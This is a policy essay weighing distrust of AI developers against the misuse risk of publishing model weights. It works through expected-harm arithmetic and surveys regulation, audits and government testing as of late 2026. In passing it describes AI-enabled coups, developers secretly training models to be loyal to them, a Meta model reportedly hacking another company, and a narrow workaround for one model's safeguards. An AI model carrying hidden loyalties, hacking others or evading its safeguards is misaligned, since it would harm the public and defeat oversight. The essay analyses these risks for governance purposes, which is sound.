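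That leaves Meta with much of the control Zuckerberg warns against. Meta would decide what its assistant can do and how much to charge for it, and could change either. Zuckerberg offers a private mode in which Meta could not see users' information, which would limit what Meta learns about people but not its power over the service. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

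Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. In September he called laboratories that do this "quite dangerous", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. The directors' new power also fails to address this danger, because it covers only models that are up for release. Meta's framework does commit it to assess the risks of using its models internally and to give the authorities summaries where appropriate, but Meta would write those summaries itself. And since Zuckerberg controls the company, directors who opposed him on something important might not remain directors for long.

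The argument from distrust still stands even though developers have not called themselves untrustworthy. An untrustworthy company is unlikely to admit it, and the argument has always come from outsiders. But the lack of such admissions means that openness can serve as a fallback only if someone forces the distrusted company to publish its model or a competitor publishes one as good.

So far the public has relied on competitors to keep closed developers in check, but competitors' reasons for releasing models openly can change. Meta gave away its best models while it sold no access to them, stopped after it reorganised to catch up with its rivals, and resumed with an older model once it had a better one to sell. For more than a year, anyone relying on Meta would have had to turn to other developers, mostly Chinese companies whose motives are no easier for outsiders to judge.

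A developer that really doubted its own judgement might also have good reason to choose Zuckerberg's remedy, giving other people a veto, over publishing the weights. It could still publish them later, but it could not undo publication. If the model could help someone start a pandemic, a company's doubts about its own judgement would be a poor reason to give the model to everyone. The veto would be worth having only if the people who held it could see the company's tests, had access to the models it kept for itself, and could keep their positions after using the veto.

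## How distrust of a developer should change a decision about one model

A short calculation helps show how much distrust of a developer should count in a particular case. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The calculation

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to publish its weights. Let *P* be the damage if the developer abuses its control over the model, for example by helping someone seize power or by exploiting customers who have no alternative. The chance of such abuse is *a* if the model is closed and *b* if it is open. Let *D* be the damage from serious misuse by outsiders, such as terrorists or criminal gangs. The chance of such misuse is *m* if the model is open and *n* if it is closed. All four chances cover the same period, such as the next year.

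Multiplying each damage by its chance gives an expected damage of *aP* + *nD* for the closed model and *bP* + *mD* for the open one. Leaving other benefits aside, opening the model is better when

(*a* − *b*)*P* > (*m* − *n*)*D*

The left side is the expected abuse that publishing prevents, and the right side is the expected misuse that it adds.

People who distrust a developer are usually thinking about how likely it is to abuse its control, but that alone doesn't tell them whether to want the weights published. Suppose one developer has a 30% chance of abusing its control if its model is closed and a 29% chance if it is open, because it keeps its computing power and its newer models either way. A second developer has a 4% chance if its model is closed and a 1% chance if it is open. The first developer is much more dangerous, but publishing its model would reduce the chance of abuse by only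 one percentage point, compared with three for the second.

The amount of danger that publishing a model removes depends on what people fear its developer will do. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, describes three ways people could use AI to seize a state. A small group might have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's, and publishing that AI would directly reduce the group's advantage. A developer might secretly train its models to be loyal to it and then sell them to governments and armies. Publishing the weights would give investigators a better chance of finding the hidden loyalty but would not remove it. Or a head of state might openly demand robot soldiers loyal to him personally. Open weights would do little to stop him, and the developer could no longer refuse him the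 model.

### A modest model and a dangerous one

Let *P* be 500 and *D* be 1,000, in any unit of damage. Publishing a modest model might reduce the chance of abuse by two percentage points and raise the chance of serious misuse by 0.1 points. Publishing a dangerous model might reduce the chance of abuse by the same amount but raise the chance of serious misuse by three points.

| Model | *a* − *b* | *m* − *n* | Abuse prevented | Misuse added | Better choice |
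|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | Open |
| Dangerous | 2% | 3% | 10 | 30 | Closed |
| Dangerous, with *a* − *b* doubled | 4% | 3% | 20 | 30 | Closed |
| Dangerous, with *a* − *b* at 7% | 7% | 3% | 35 | 30 | Open |

For the dangerous model, the decision changes only when *a* − *b* rises above 6%. A scandal that doubled everyone's suspicion of the developer would not change it, even if publishing then removed twice as much danger as before.

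The answer depends just as much on how bad people think abuse would be. If *P* were above 1,500 instead of 500, releasing the dangerous model openly would be better even with *a* − *b* at 2%. So two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about the release, because one thinks rule by an AI company would be much worse than a pandemic.

### Measurements and guesses

Nobody has measured any of the six quantities directly. Tests of what models can do help researchers estimate *m* and *n*, but they don't measure the chance of an attack.

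The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closest to estimating *m* − *n*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in that same scenario, the leading models also had closed weights and protection against jailbreaking, and companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Together, these measures lowered the median estimate by 0.85 percentage points. Closed weights can account for only part of that reduction, because screening would help even if every model were open.

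The experts also misjudged how fast AI was improving. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Their estimates of how AI would change the risk may be more accurate than their timelines, but nobody can check those estimates yet.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect of AI that helps design attacks and raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. But these estimates compare AI that helps attackers with AI that doesn't, so they would equal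 the effect of publishing one model only if attackers could get no such help from the closed version or from anything else.

The figures for abuse are weaker still. Davidson guesses that there is about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years, and would have put the chance of a coup at around 2% without AI. His guess is for *a*, not *a* − *b*, and it covers presidents as well as companies. According to *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, which introduces an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, researchers do not yet know whether sudden power grabs matter more than a gradual loss of influence by ordinary people, and the two may need different remedies.

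It is still instructive to put the two sets of guesses together. Spread evenly, 10% over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. If publishing a model removed that whole risk for a year but added 0.85 points to the chance of an epidemic, opening it would be better only if a coup were at least 2.4 times as bad as the epidemic. Many people would say that a lasting dictatorship is. If publishing removed only a tenth of the risk, which is more realistic for a single model, the coup would have to be 24 times as bad. (Davidson expects the risk to peak when AI becomes very powerful, so an even spread is too low for some years and too high for others.)

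Publishing can also help other people seize power. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that once open models can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos, a smaller group could disrupt a state's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. In the calculation, a coup by outsiders counts as misuse and so belongs on the right side. Someone who fears a coup by anyone, not just the developer, may find that publishing reduces the total danger very little or increases it.

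### Other effects of distrust

Suppose a developer reports that publishing a model would add half a percentage point to the chance of serious misuse. With *a* − *b* at 2%, the comparison is 10 against 5, so the model should be open. But the public may suspect that the developer has hidden bad test results. If there is a one-in-four chance that it has done so and the true increase is 5 points, the expected increase rises to about 1.6 points. The comparison is then 10 against 16, and the model should stay closed. Distrust of the developer is a reason for caution in this case, although it was a reason to publish in the earlier examples.

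A company that earns its money from a closed model is tempted to do the opposite and exaggerate the danger. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that it keeps the subscription revenue whether or not keeping the model closed protects anyone, while a company that gains customers by publishing may leave other people to suffer the harm from misuse. People who distrust a developer's tests should therefore be more sceptical of whichever conclusion would benefit the developer.

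Poor security changes *n*, because keeping the weights private prevents less misuse if foreign spies can easily steal them. Suppose that abuse would do 500 units of damage and misuse would do 1,000. Suppose also that the chance of abuse is 5% if the model is closed and 1% if it is open, while the chance of misuse is 0.5% if it is closed and 3.5% if it is open. Closing is better, because publishing would prevent 20 units of expected damage but add 30. If weak security raises the closed model's chance of misuse to 2%, publishing still prevents 20 units but adds only 15, so it becomes the better choice.

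However, better security would reduce expected damage more than publishing the model would. In this example, the expected damage is 45 if the model is closed but poorly guarded, 40 if it is open, and 30 if it is closed and well guarded. A developer should not be able to use its own poor security to justify a dangerous release.

Theft also helps some attackers much more than others. In Commey's mathematical model of release decisions, sophisticated attackers such as states need about a year on average to steal, copy or build a substitute for a closed model. They have a 61% chance of succeeding within one year, so immediate publication adds 39 percentage points to their chance of access. Amateurs have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication accounts for nearly all of their access. The one-year average is an assumption, but the contrast is plausible. A developer that cannot keep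 out foreign intelligence services therefore has a weaker case for closing a model whose main danger is espionage. Its case for closing a model that could teach amateurs to make bioweapons is hardly any weaker, unless the thieves post the weights online.

Distrust can also affect *P*. Davidson thinks a seizure of power by one person would be worse than a seizure by ten people, who would bring more points of view and have to compromise. He also thinks it would matter whether the new rulers were competent and let other ideas flourish. A developer run by a dogmatic founder with no effective board may be no more likely to seize power than its rivals, but people could reasonably fear the result more if it did.

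### Trusted and distrusted developers

Suppose publishing a trusted developer's model would reduce the chance of abuse by 0.2 percentage points, and publishing a distrusted developer's model would reduce it by 2. As before, publishing a harmless model adds 0.1 points to the chance of misuse, and publishing a dangerous one adds 3.

| | Harmless model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted developer** | 1 against 1: other benefits favour opening | 1 against 30: keep closed |
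| **Distrusted developer** | 10 against 1: open | 10 against 30: keep closed |

Whether to publish the trusted developer's harmless model depends on benefits that the calculation leaves out. Tse and colleagues group the benefits of open weights under oversight, research, wider use, and the spread of power. The first three are good reasons to publish. If the spread of power means that the developer has less power to abuse, counting it again would be a mistake, because the left side already includes it.

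Distrust of the developer does not change the decision for either model in the table, but it does for models in between. With these numbers, a trusted developer should keep a model closed if publishing it would add more than 0.1 points to the chance of misuse, while a distrusted developer should do so only above 1 point. If publishing would add half a point, its expected harm is 5, compared with 1 for keeping the model closed at the trusted developer and 10 at the distrusted one. The trusted developer should therefore keep the model closed and the distrusted one should publish it. This difference makes sense if the distrusted developer would really do more damage with sole control.

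When a distrusted developer has a dangerous model, releasing it openly and keeping it closed are both bad options. Keeping it closed is less bad, but the developer may still abuse it, and the public needs some other way to reduce that danger.

Commey's much larger calculation also suggests that the danger of misuse often matters more than distrust. It compares four policies: closed access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, and immediate publication with or without safeguards. The starting assumptions include no one-off harm from a closed developer being hacked or falling under political control. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, in which this harm ranged from zero to more than the irreversible harm of publishing in the starting case. Closed access was best in 25.8% of combinations in the lowest quarter of that range and 12.7% in the highest. When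 Commey sorted the same combinations by the amount of misuse by amateurs, closed access was best in 2.5% of the lowest quarter and 38.2% of the highest.

These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Closed access was best in 18.3% of all combinations, but in 7.7% with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The exercise is better evidence about which assumptions matter than about which policy is right. It also shows that a choice between two options can miss a better one. With Commey's starting assumptions, early access for defenders followed by publication beat both permanent closure and immediate release.

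### The saint and the villain

If a trustworthy developer and an untrustworthy one have identical model weights, *a* differs greatly between them. *m* is the same for both, because a published copy is equally dangerous whoever published it.

The saint would not abuse the model, so the left side of the calculation is close to zero. The saint should publish a harmless model for its ordinary benefits and keep a dangerous one closed. The villain's case depends on how much power publishing would take away. Suppose the villain has a 30% chance of abusing a closed model, and publishing a dangerous model adds 30 units of expected misuse. If publication reduced the chance of abuse to 5%, it would prevent 125 units of damage and be well worth it. If the villain had other means and the chance fell only to 25%, publication would prevent 25 units and the model should stay closed. (A villain is of course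 unlikely to publish a model in order to lose power, so somebody else would have to force the release.)

A trustworthy developer can also change. Its leader might retire, lose a boardroom fight or receive an order from a government, so the chance of abuse depends on everyone who might later control the weights. Konwinski notes that democracy rests on deep scepticism of concentrated power. By that standard, a trustworthy developer that keeps its weights closed should welcome rules that would also restrain an untrustworthy one.

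Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), written soon after OpenAI's launch, considers a careless developer as well as a villain. Dr Good wants to test a powerful AI for years before switching it on, while Dr Amoral wants to finish first. If Dr Good publishes the work, Dr Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so the most careless person in the world decides how soon the AI is switched on. Alexander thought people were so likely to lose control of a superhuman AI that he would be pleasantly surprised if even a villain managed to control one. On this view, serious misuse includes accidents caused by people who mean no harm, and the villain's intentions are a secondary problem.

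Alexander has since become neutral on open weights. In 2026 he explained in Astral Codex Ten that he and other early critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had them could be a frontier laboratory. But training the next model takes enormous computing power, so most people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it. This makes Dr Amoral less dangerous than Alexander first thought. The objection would become stronger again if a published model could do most of the work of designing its successor on hardware that many people could afford.

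### When a rival has already published

Suppose a distrusted developer has a dangerous model, but a rival has already published one that is just as good. Criminals can use the rival's model, so keeping the distrusted developer's model closed prevents little misuse. Customers and investigators can use the rival's model too, so the distrusted developer has less power that it could abuse. Both sides of the calculation therefore shrink, and if *a* − *b* and *m* − *n* each fell to 0.1%, the comparison would be 0.5 against 1. Such rough estimates can't settle a comparison that close, so the decision could reasonably rest on ordinary benefits.

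Distrust of a developer is a weak reason to publish its model when a rival has already released an equal one openly. Publishing is safest in that case, but the rival's release already provides most of the check on the developer. A closed rival with an equal model would also provide some check, because customers could switch to it, and criminals would not gain an unmonitored copy.

The two models must also be about equally easy to run. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. If a second model did the same work on one desktop computer, *m* − *n* would not shrink nearly as much.

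The rival might instead be a hostile state that has an equal model and shares it with nobody. Keeping the developer's model closed then takes nothing away from the state, but it may deprive defenders at home. Misuse by amateurs still counts, because they can't use the state's model. Under Commey's formula for this case, publication is better if the yearly benefits to defenders and other users, minus the yearly harm from extra misuse by amateurs, are greater than the one-off loss from an irreversible release multiplied by a discount rate. With a one-off loss of 20 and Commey's discount rate of 35%, the net benefit would have to exceed 7 a year.

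### What the two sides can accept

Supporters of openness can accept that a sufficiently dangerous model should stay closed even if its developer is corrupt. People who would decide by a model's capabilities can accept that keeping it closed has a downside when its developer is unaccountable, and that the decision should take this into account. Both groups can agree to release harmless models openly, whoever made them.

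They would still disagree about how much power a developer loses when it publishes, how bad abuse would be compared with misuse, and who should have to prove their case when the evidence is poor. Alexander wrote in 2015 that even a world run by Google did not "weigh on the same scale" as the destruction of humanity. In 2026 he gave the fear of corporate control more weight, writing that open weights might make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He added that there are other ways to stay free, but fewer and harder ones.

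Some people reject adding up expected harms when one of them is permanent domination. They can cite Davidson's observation that today's dictators have to share some power with the people they depend on, who might otherwise revolt. A ruler whose soldiers, officials and workers were all machines would not have to, so people might never be able to remove that ruler. If preventing permanent domination matters more than preventing any amount of recoverable harm, even a tiny reduction in its probability would justify publishing the model.

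That rule supports publishing a model only when the misuse people fear is recoverable, as most hacking is. Other misuse could do permanent harm. An engineered pandemic might end civilisation, and an outsider might use published weights to seize power. If publishing a model made permanent domination by the developer 0.1 percentage points less likely but some other permanent disaster 0.2 points more likely, someone who cared only about permanent harms would still have reason to keep the model closed.

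Political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) raise a different objection. They hold that a person with a master is unfree even if the master is kind and never interferes. On this view, a developer with unchecked power over people wrongs them even if it never abuses that power, so a closed model is objectionable even when *a* is low, as with the saint. Critics answer that unchecked power is bad because it makes interference more likely, which *a* already measures.

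Even if the republicans are right, they have reason to hesitate over publishing a dangerous model. People would no longer depend on one company's goodwill, but they would depend on the goodwill of every stranger who had downloaded the model. The republican view supports making the people who control such a model answerable to the public more strongly than it supports publishing it.

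## Outside checks on developers in place of open release

A government or an independent body could hold an AI company accountable to the public without anyone publishing its model weights. Such a check can restrain a developer much less than open release would and still be the better choice, because it doesn't give criminals the model. The argument that distrust of developers justifies open release depends on the assumption that no outside check would work better.

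In one of the earlier examples, publishing a dangerous model prevented 35 units of expected damage from abuse but added 30 from misuse, so the public gained 5. With the same 500 units of damage at stake, an outside check that made abuse two percentage points less likely would prevent 10 units of expected damage, twice the gain from publishing, as long as the check did little harm.

### Limits that developers set for themselves

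Under a voluntary safety framework, the company that people distrust sets the limit, runs the test and reports the result. If it badly wants to release a model, it can set the limit just above what the model can do, test half-heartedly, or rewrite the framework, as several developers rewrote their pledges to pause.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would leave some of these weaknesses in place. Khan's (2026) clause-by-clause review, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, shows that the developer would write its own framework, report publicly on its own compliance, and decide what to leave out to protect security and trade secrets. Khan thinks those grounds could cover almost anything. One remedy would be to have companies file a complete copy with a regulator and have someone else settle disputes over what the public may see.

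ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would go further and have the government set minimum standards for every framework. Companies would contribute expertise but not write the standards, and no revision could allow less safety than the one before. A company could then no longer drop below the minimum because a competitor had. The standards would be hard to write. Khan points out that nobody agrees on how to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself, so a regulator could probably write a useful minimum for biological tests much sooner than for either of those.

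### Government testing

If a government institute runs the tests, the company can't choose easy ones or keep a bad result to itself. CAISI, a US government institute, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for frontier AI by the think tank CSIS. The agreements are voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline to sign one.

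OpenAI's proposal would make CAISI's tests compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a company could release its model if the agency missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. If the agency could test two models a month and three companies each finished one in the same month, the third model could be released untested. Anthropic's proposal, by contrast, would let the government block the release of a model that failed its test.

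A test before release also comes too late for some kinds of abuse. A company may use a new model internally for months before customers see it, for example to design the next one. ARI would have the government examine models that a company only uses itself, and inspect the company as well. It wants a permanent team like the one the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses to supervise the largest banks. Besides finding models that crossed a danger threshold while the company did nothing, the government could then find companies that never ran the test. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research AI does and how closely people oversee it.

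Of the proposals here, ARI's comes closest to checking what people who distrust developers fear most, because its list of dangers includes large-scale manipulation. But a company could also gain enormous power legally, by outcompeting everyone else with a model that passes every test. A safety examiner would have no reason to object, so competition law would have to address that risk.

### Audits

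An auditor can find out whether a company has kept its promises, but that may not help much if the promises are weak. ARI separates whether a developer follows its framework from whether the framework is good enough. A company that set its danger threshold too high for any model to reach would pass every compliance audit. ARI would eventually let private firms check compliance, but only the government would judge whether the frameworks are adequate.

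An auditor that hopes for more work also has a reason to be gentle with the company that hires it. ARI believes no healthy market in independent AI verifiers exists yet, so government examiners would do all the work at first. If enough good firms appeared, each developer would choose one accredited firm for each type of risk, and the government would assign a second. The government would settle disagreements between the two firms and keep doing some examinations itself to maintain its ability to check the firms' work.

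*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Several bodies could try different methods and compete for developers, but the most lenient might attract the most business. Ball recognises this danger and tries to guard against it. Victims of misuse would also be unable to sue a certified developer.

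Ball's bargain suits closed models better than open ones, because a certifier might expect developers to monitor for illicit requests, which developers of open models often cannot do. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change with the next generation.

### Employees and outside researchers

Employees often know things an auditor would never think to ask about. CSIS reports that safety researchers generally regard legal protection for whistleblowers as cheap and highly effective. Whistleblowing may be the best check on secret abuse, because a company that wanted to secretly train a model to be loyal to it would probably need several people's help, and any of them could report it. This check will weaken as AI does more of the work, since fewer people will see what the company is doing.

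The law may also protect only certain disclosures. Illinois's new law covers reports of violations of the law itself, so it might not help employees in a dispute like the one at OpenAI over what staff could tell METR, an outside evaluator. Protected reports also achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them.

Outside researchers could do for closed models some of what they already do for open ones. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, an essay published in June 2026, the academics Asawa and Gonzalez complain that companies now decide who gets access, when, what they may study and how much they may publish. They suggest secure arrangements that would let trusted researchers examine a model's inner workings. They also want proper rules for access, because scrutiny isn't impartial if a company can withdraw access from a critic.

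Guaranteed access to closed models would give outside researchers much of what they get from open weights, without giving everyone else a copy. It would remove some of the secrecy about how a model behaves. But fewer people could examine the model, and whoever approved the researchers might favour famous universities. Researchers who study a model also can't see what its developer does with it.

### The institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez propose

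Asawa and Gonzalez think policymakers depend too heavily on the companies they are trying to regulate, because hardly anyone else understands how the best models work. Existing evaluators help, but they mostly react to what companies build. Asawa and Gonzalez propose non-profit institutions with enough money and computing power to do research at the frontier, train researchers and officials, and advise governments.

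These institutions would share knowledge without always publishing weights or the secrets that set companies apart. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this to nuclear weapons. Governments kept the designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and argue with official policy. They also mention medicine, where a company develops a vaccine but regulators and outside researchers help decide whether people should use it.

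The proposal addresses a lack of expertise that would weaken every other check, since an examiner who doesn't understand how companies build models may not know what to ask. But the institutions could not inspect a developer or stop a release unless a law gave them that power, so the proposal alone would not restrain a company that ignored good advice.

The institutions might also turn to commercial funding, as OpenAI did. Asawa and Gonzalez admit that today's leading developers arguably set out to do something similar, until the cost of research led them to set up for-profit companies. To prevent this, Asawa and Gonzalez propose permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists. Money from industry could bring back the conflict of interest, and a new government could cancel public grants, so a large endowment would be safer. The institutions would need a very large one to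 train their own frontier models.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Lawmakers also have to decide whom the checks should cover. Many proposals apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue instead for entity-based regulation, in which rules apply to the developer as an organisation rather than to each model. For example, the rules might cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

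They think training compute has become a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better results by reasoning for longer before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, but it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Lawmakers could instead try to regulate models for having dangerous abilities, but then companies would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

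Some dangers come from the developer rather than from a particular model. A company might let a foreign state steal a valuable training method, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such thefts. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose internal failures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, seldom become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

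The main objection is that equally capable models would face different rules. Suppose one company spends $2 billion a year on AI and another spends $300 million, partly by distilling the first company's models. Both build models that could help a criminal do the same damage, but only the larger company has to follow the rules. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

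The objection is convincing about misuse and less so about abuse of power. The damage outsiders can do with published weights depends on the model, so a test before open release should apply to every sufficiently capable model, whoever made it. The power a company can gain from its own models also depends on its chips, money and customers, so it is reasonable to require only large companies to report on their internal use of AI or admit permanent examiners.

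Entity-based rules bring the developer back into the decision by giving it duties, without requiring anyone to judge its character. Every company above the spending limit would have the same duties, however trustworthy its leaders were. A regulator would need to show how much the company spent and whether it had done what the law required, which is much easier to prove in court than bad intentions. Companies might split themselves up to stay below the limit, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious.

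### The law in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that base their heaviest duties on both the company and the model. Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act, drawing on CSIS and, for Illinois, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

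| Law | In force | Outside evaluation | Time to report a serious incident | Protects whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | 15 days | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Compulsory annual audit | 72 hours | Yes |
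| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Not compulsory, but a voluntary code asks for it, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, through a separate EU law |

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws would have required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois kept it. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it has substantially complied with the law and to explain any departures. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor does not judge whether the developer's danger thresholds are strict enough. The developer may also change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

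The fines are small for the companies that matter most. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. In August, Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $3 million every 24 minutes. A critical audit would probably hurt such a company's reputation more than a fine would hurt its finances.

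The laws may also miss some of the strongest models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI counted only three models above 10^26 calculations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. These are outsiders' estimates, but they support Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about thresholds based on computing power. The American definitions of catastrophe are also narrow, requiring a single incident with mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. They would not cover a developer that used AI to gain political influence without causing such casualties or damage. The EU's code of practice also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

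The state laws give open models no general exemption. An earlier text of the Illinois bill, Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defined deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers publishing weights. A large open developer therefore has much the same duties as a closed one, but it could disclose a serious danger and publish the weights anyway. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which an open developer can't do to other people's copies. None of the three newer laws includes that requirement.

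The EU's AI Act applies lighter rules to open models unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its architecture and use, does not have to prepare most of the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 calculations, and the European AI Office can also designate models trained with fewer. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether the model is open or closed.

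This comes close to deciding by capability, since releasing a model openly reduces the paperwork if the model is modest but not if it is dangerous. But some duties are hard to carry out after a model is published. For example, a developer cannot report an incident on a private machine if it never hears about it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

People who distrust AI companies may distrust governments just as much, and the events of June 2026 gave them reason to. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before the models went to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The order stated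 that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled the first signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly because of phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. One worry was that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to comply. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially asking the model to read some code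 and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known more than they told the company. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress piece strongly critical of the administration, allows that the action may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't tell, because the government did not publish its evidence. The legal basis is also uncertain. The Cato Institute (2026) cites research that raises significant doubts about whether export controls were meant to cover AI models, and Just Security argues that compulsory licensing would need either a new law or an existing power that the executive order does not invoke.

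On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a wider release. A former Biden administration adviser called the approval process "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the public still did not know which models the framework covered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then refused, despite an agreement in September, to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

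A government that can delay a release for secret reasons has great power over the company. The James Madison Institute warns that officials could demand concessions for approval, at first for the public good and later to restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a new model before an election. The US government also has a conflict of interest over Anthropic. While one department was restricting Anthropic's models, the Defense Department was fighting in court to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

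These events are strong evidence against secret checks that no legislature has approved, but weaker evidence against testing under a published law. ARI would let senior officials halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of severe harm. Under that rule, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June or let Anthropic restore its models. Instead, Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

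Open weights offer some protection from a government that ignores the courts, because no official can withdraw the copies people already have. Someone who fears the state more than the companies therefore has a reason to favor openness even if companies were better regulated. If the model is dangerous, they still have to weigh that protection against the harm criminals could do with the same copies.

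### Rules that protect large companies

Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which Kahn summarises as using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replies that the effect of regulation depends on the specific rules, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose ones that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

The state laws support Amodei's position to some extent, since their heaviest duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. But small companies hope to grow, and Khan compares audits and compulsory tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Publicly funded tests would reduce the larger company's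 advantage.

Large companies can also influence the tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it evaluates. A regulator should consult companies because they know the most about their own models, but it also needs other experts who can tell when the advice is self-serving. The institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez propose would help with this.

Secret rules help established companies even more. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes how the White House showed its voluntary framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that has read the rules can prepare for them, but its competitors have to guess. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. The framework, which Congress never made into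 law, is the clearest recent example of the unfairness that Sacks warns about.

### Weights published abroad

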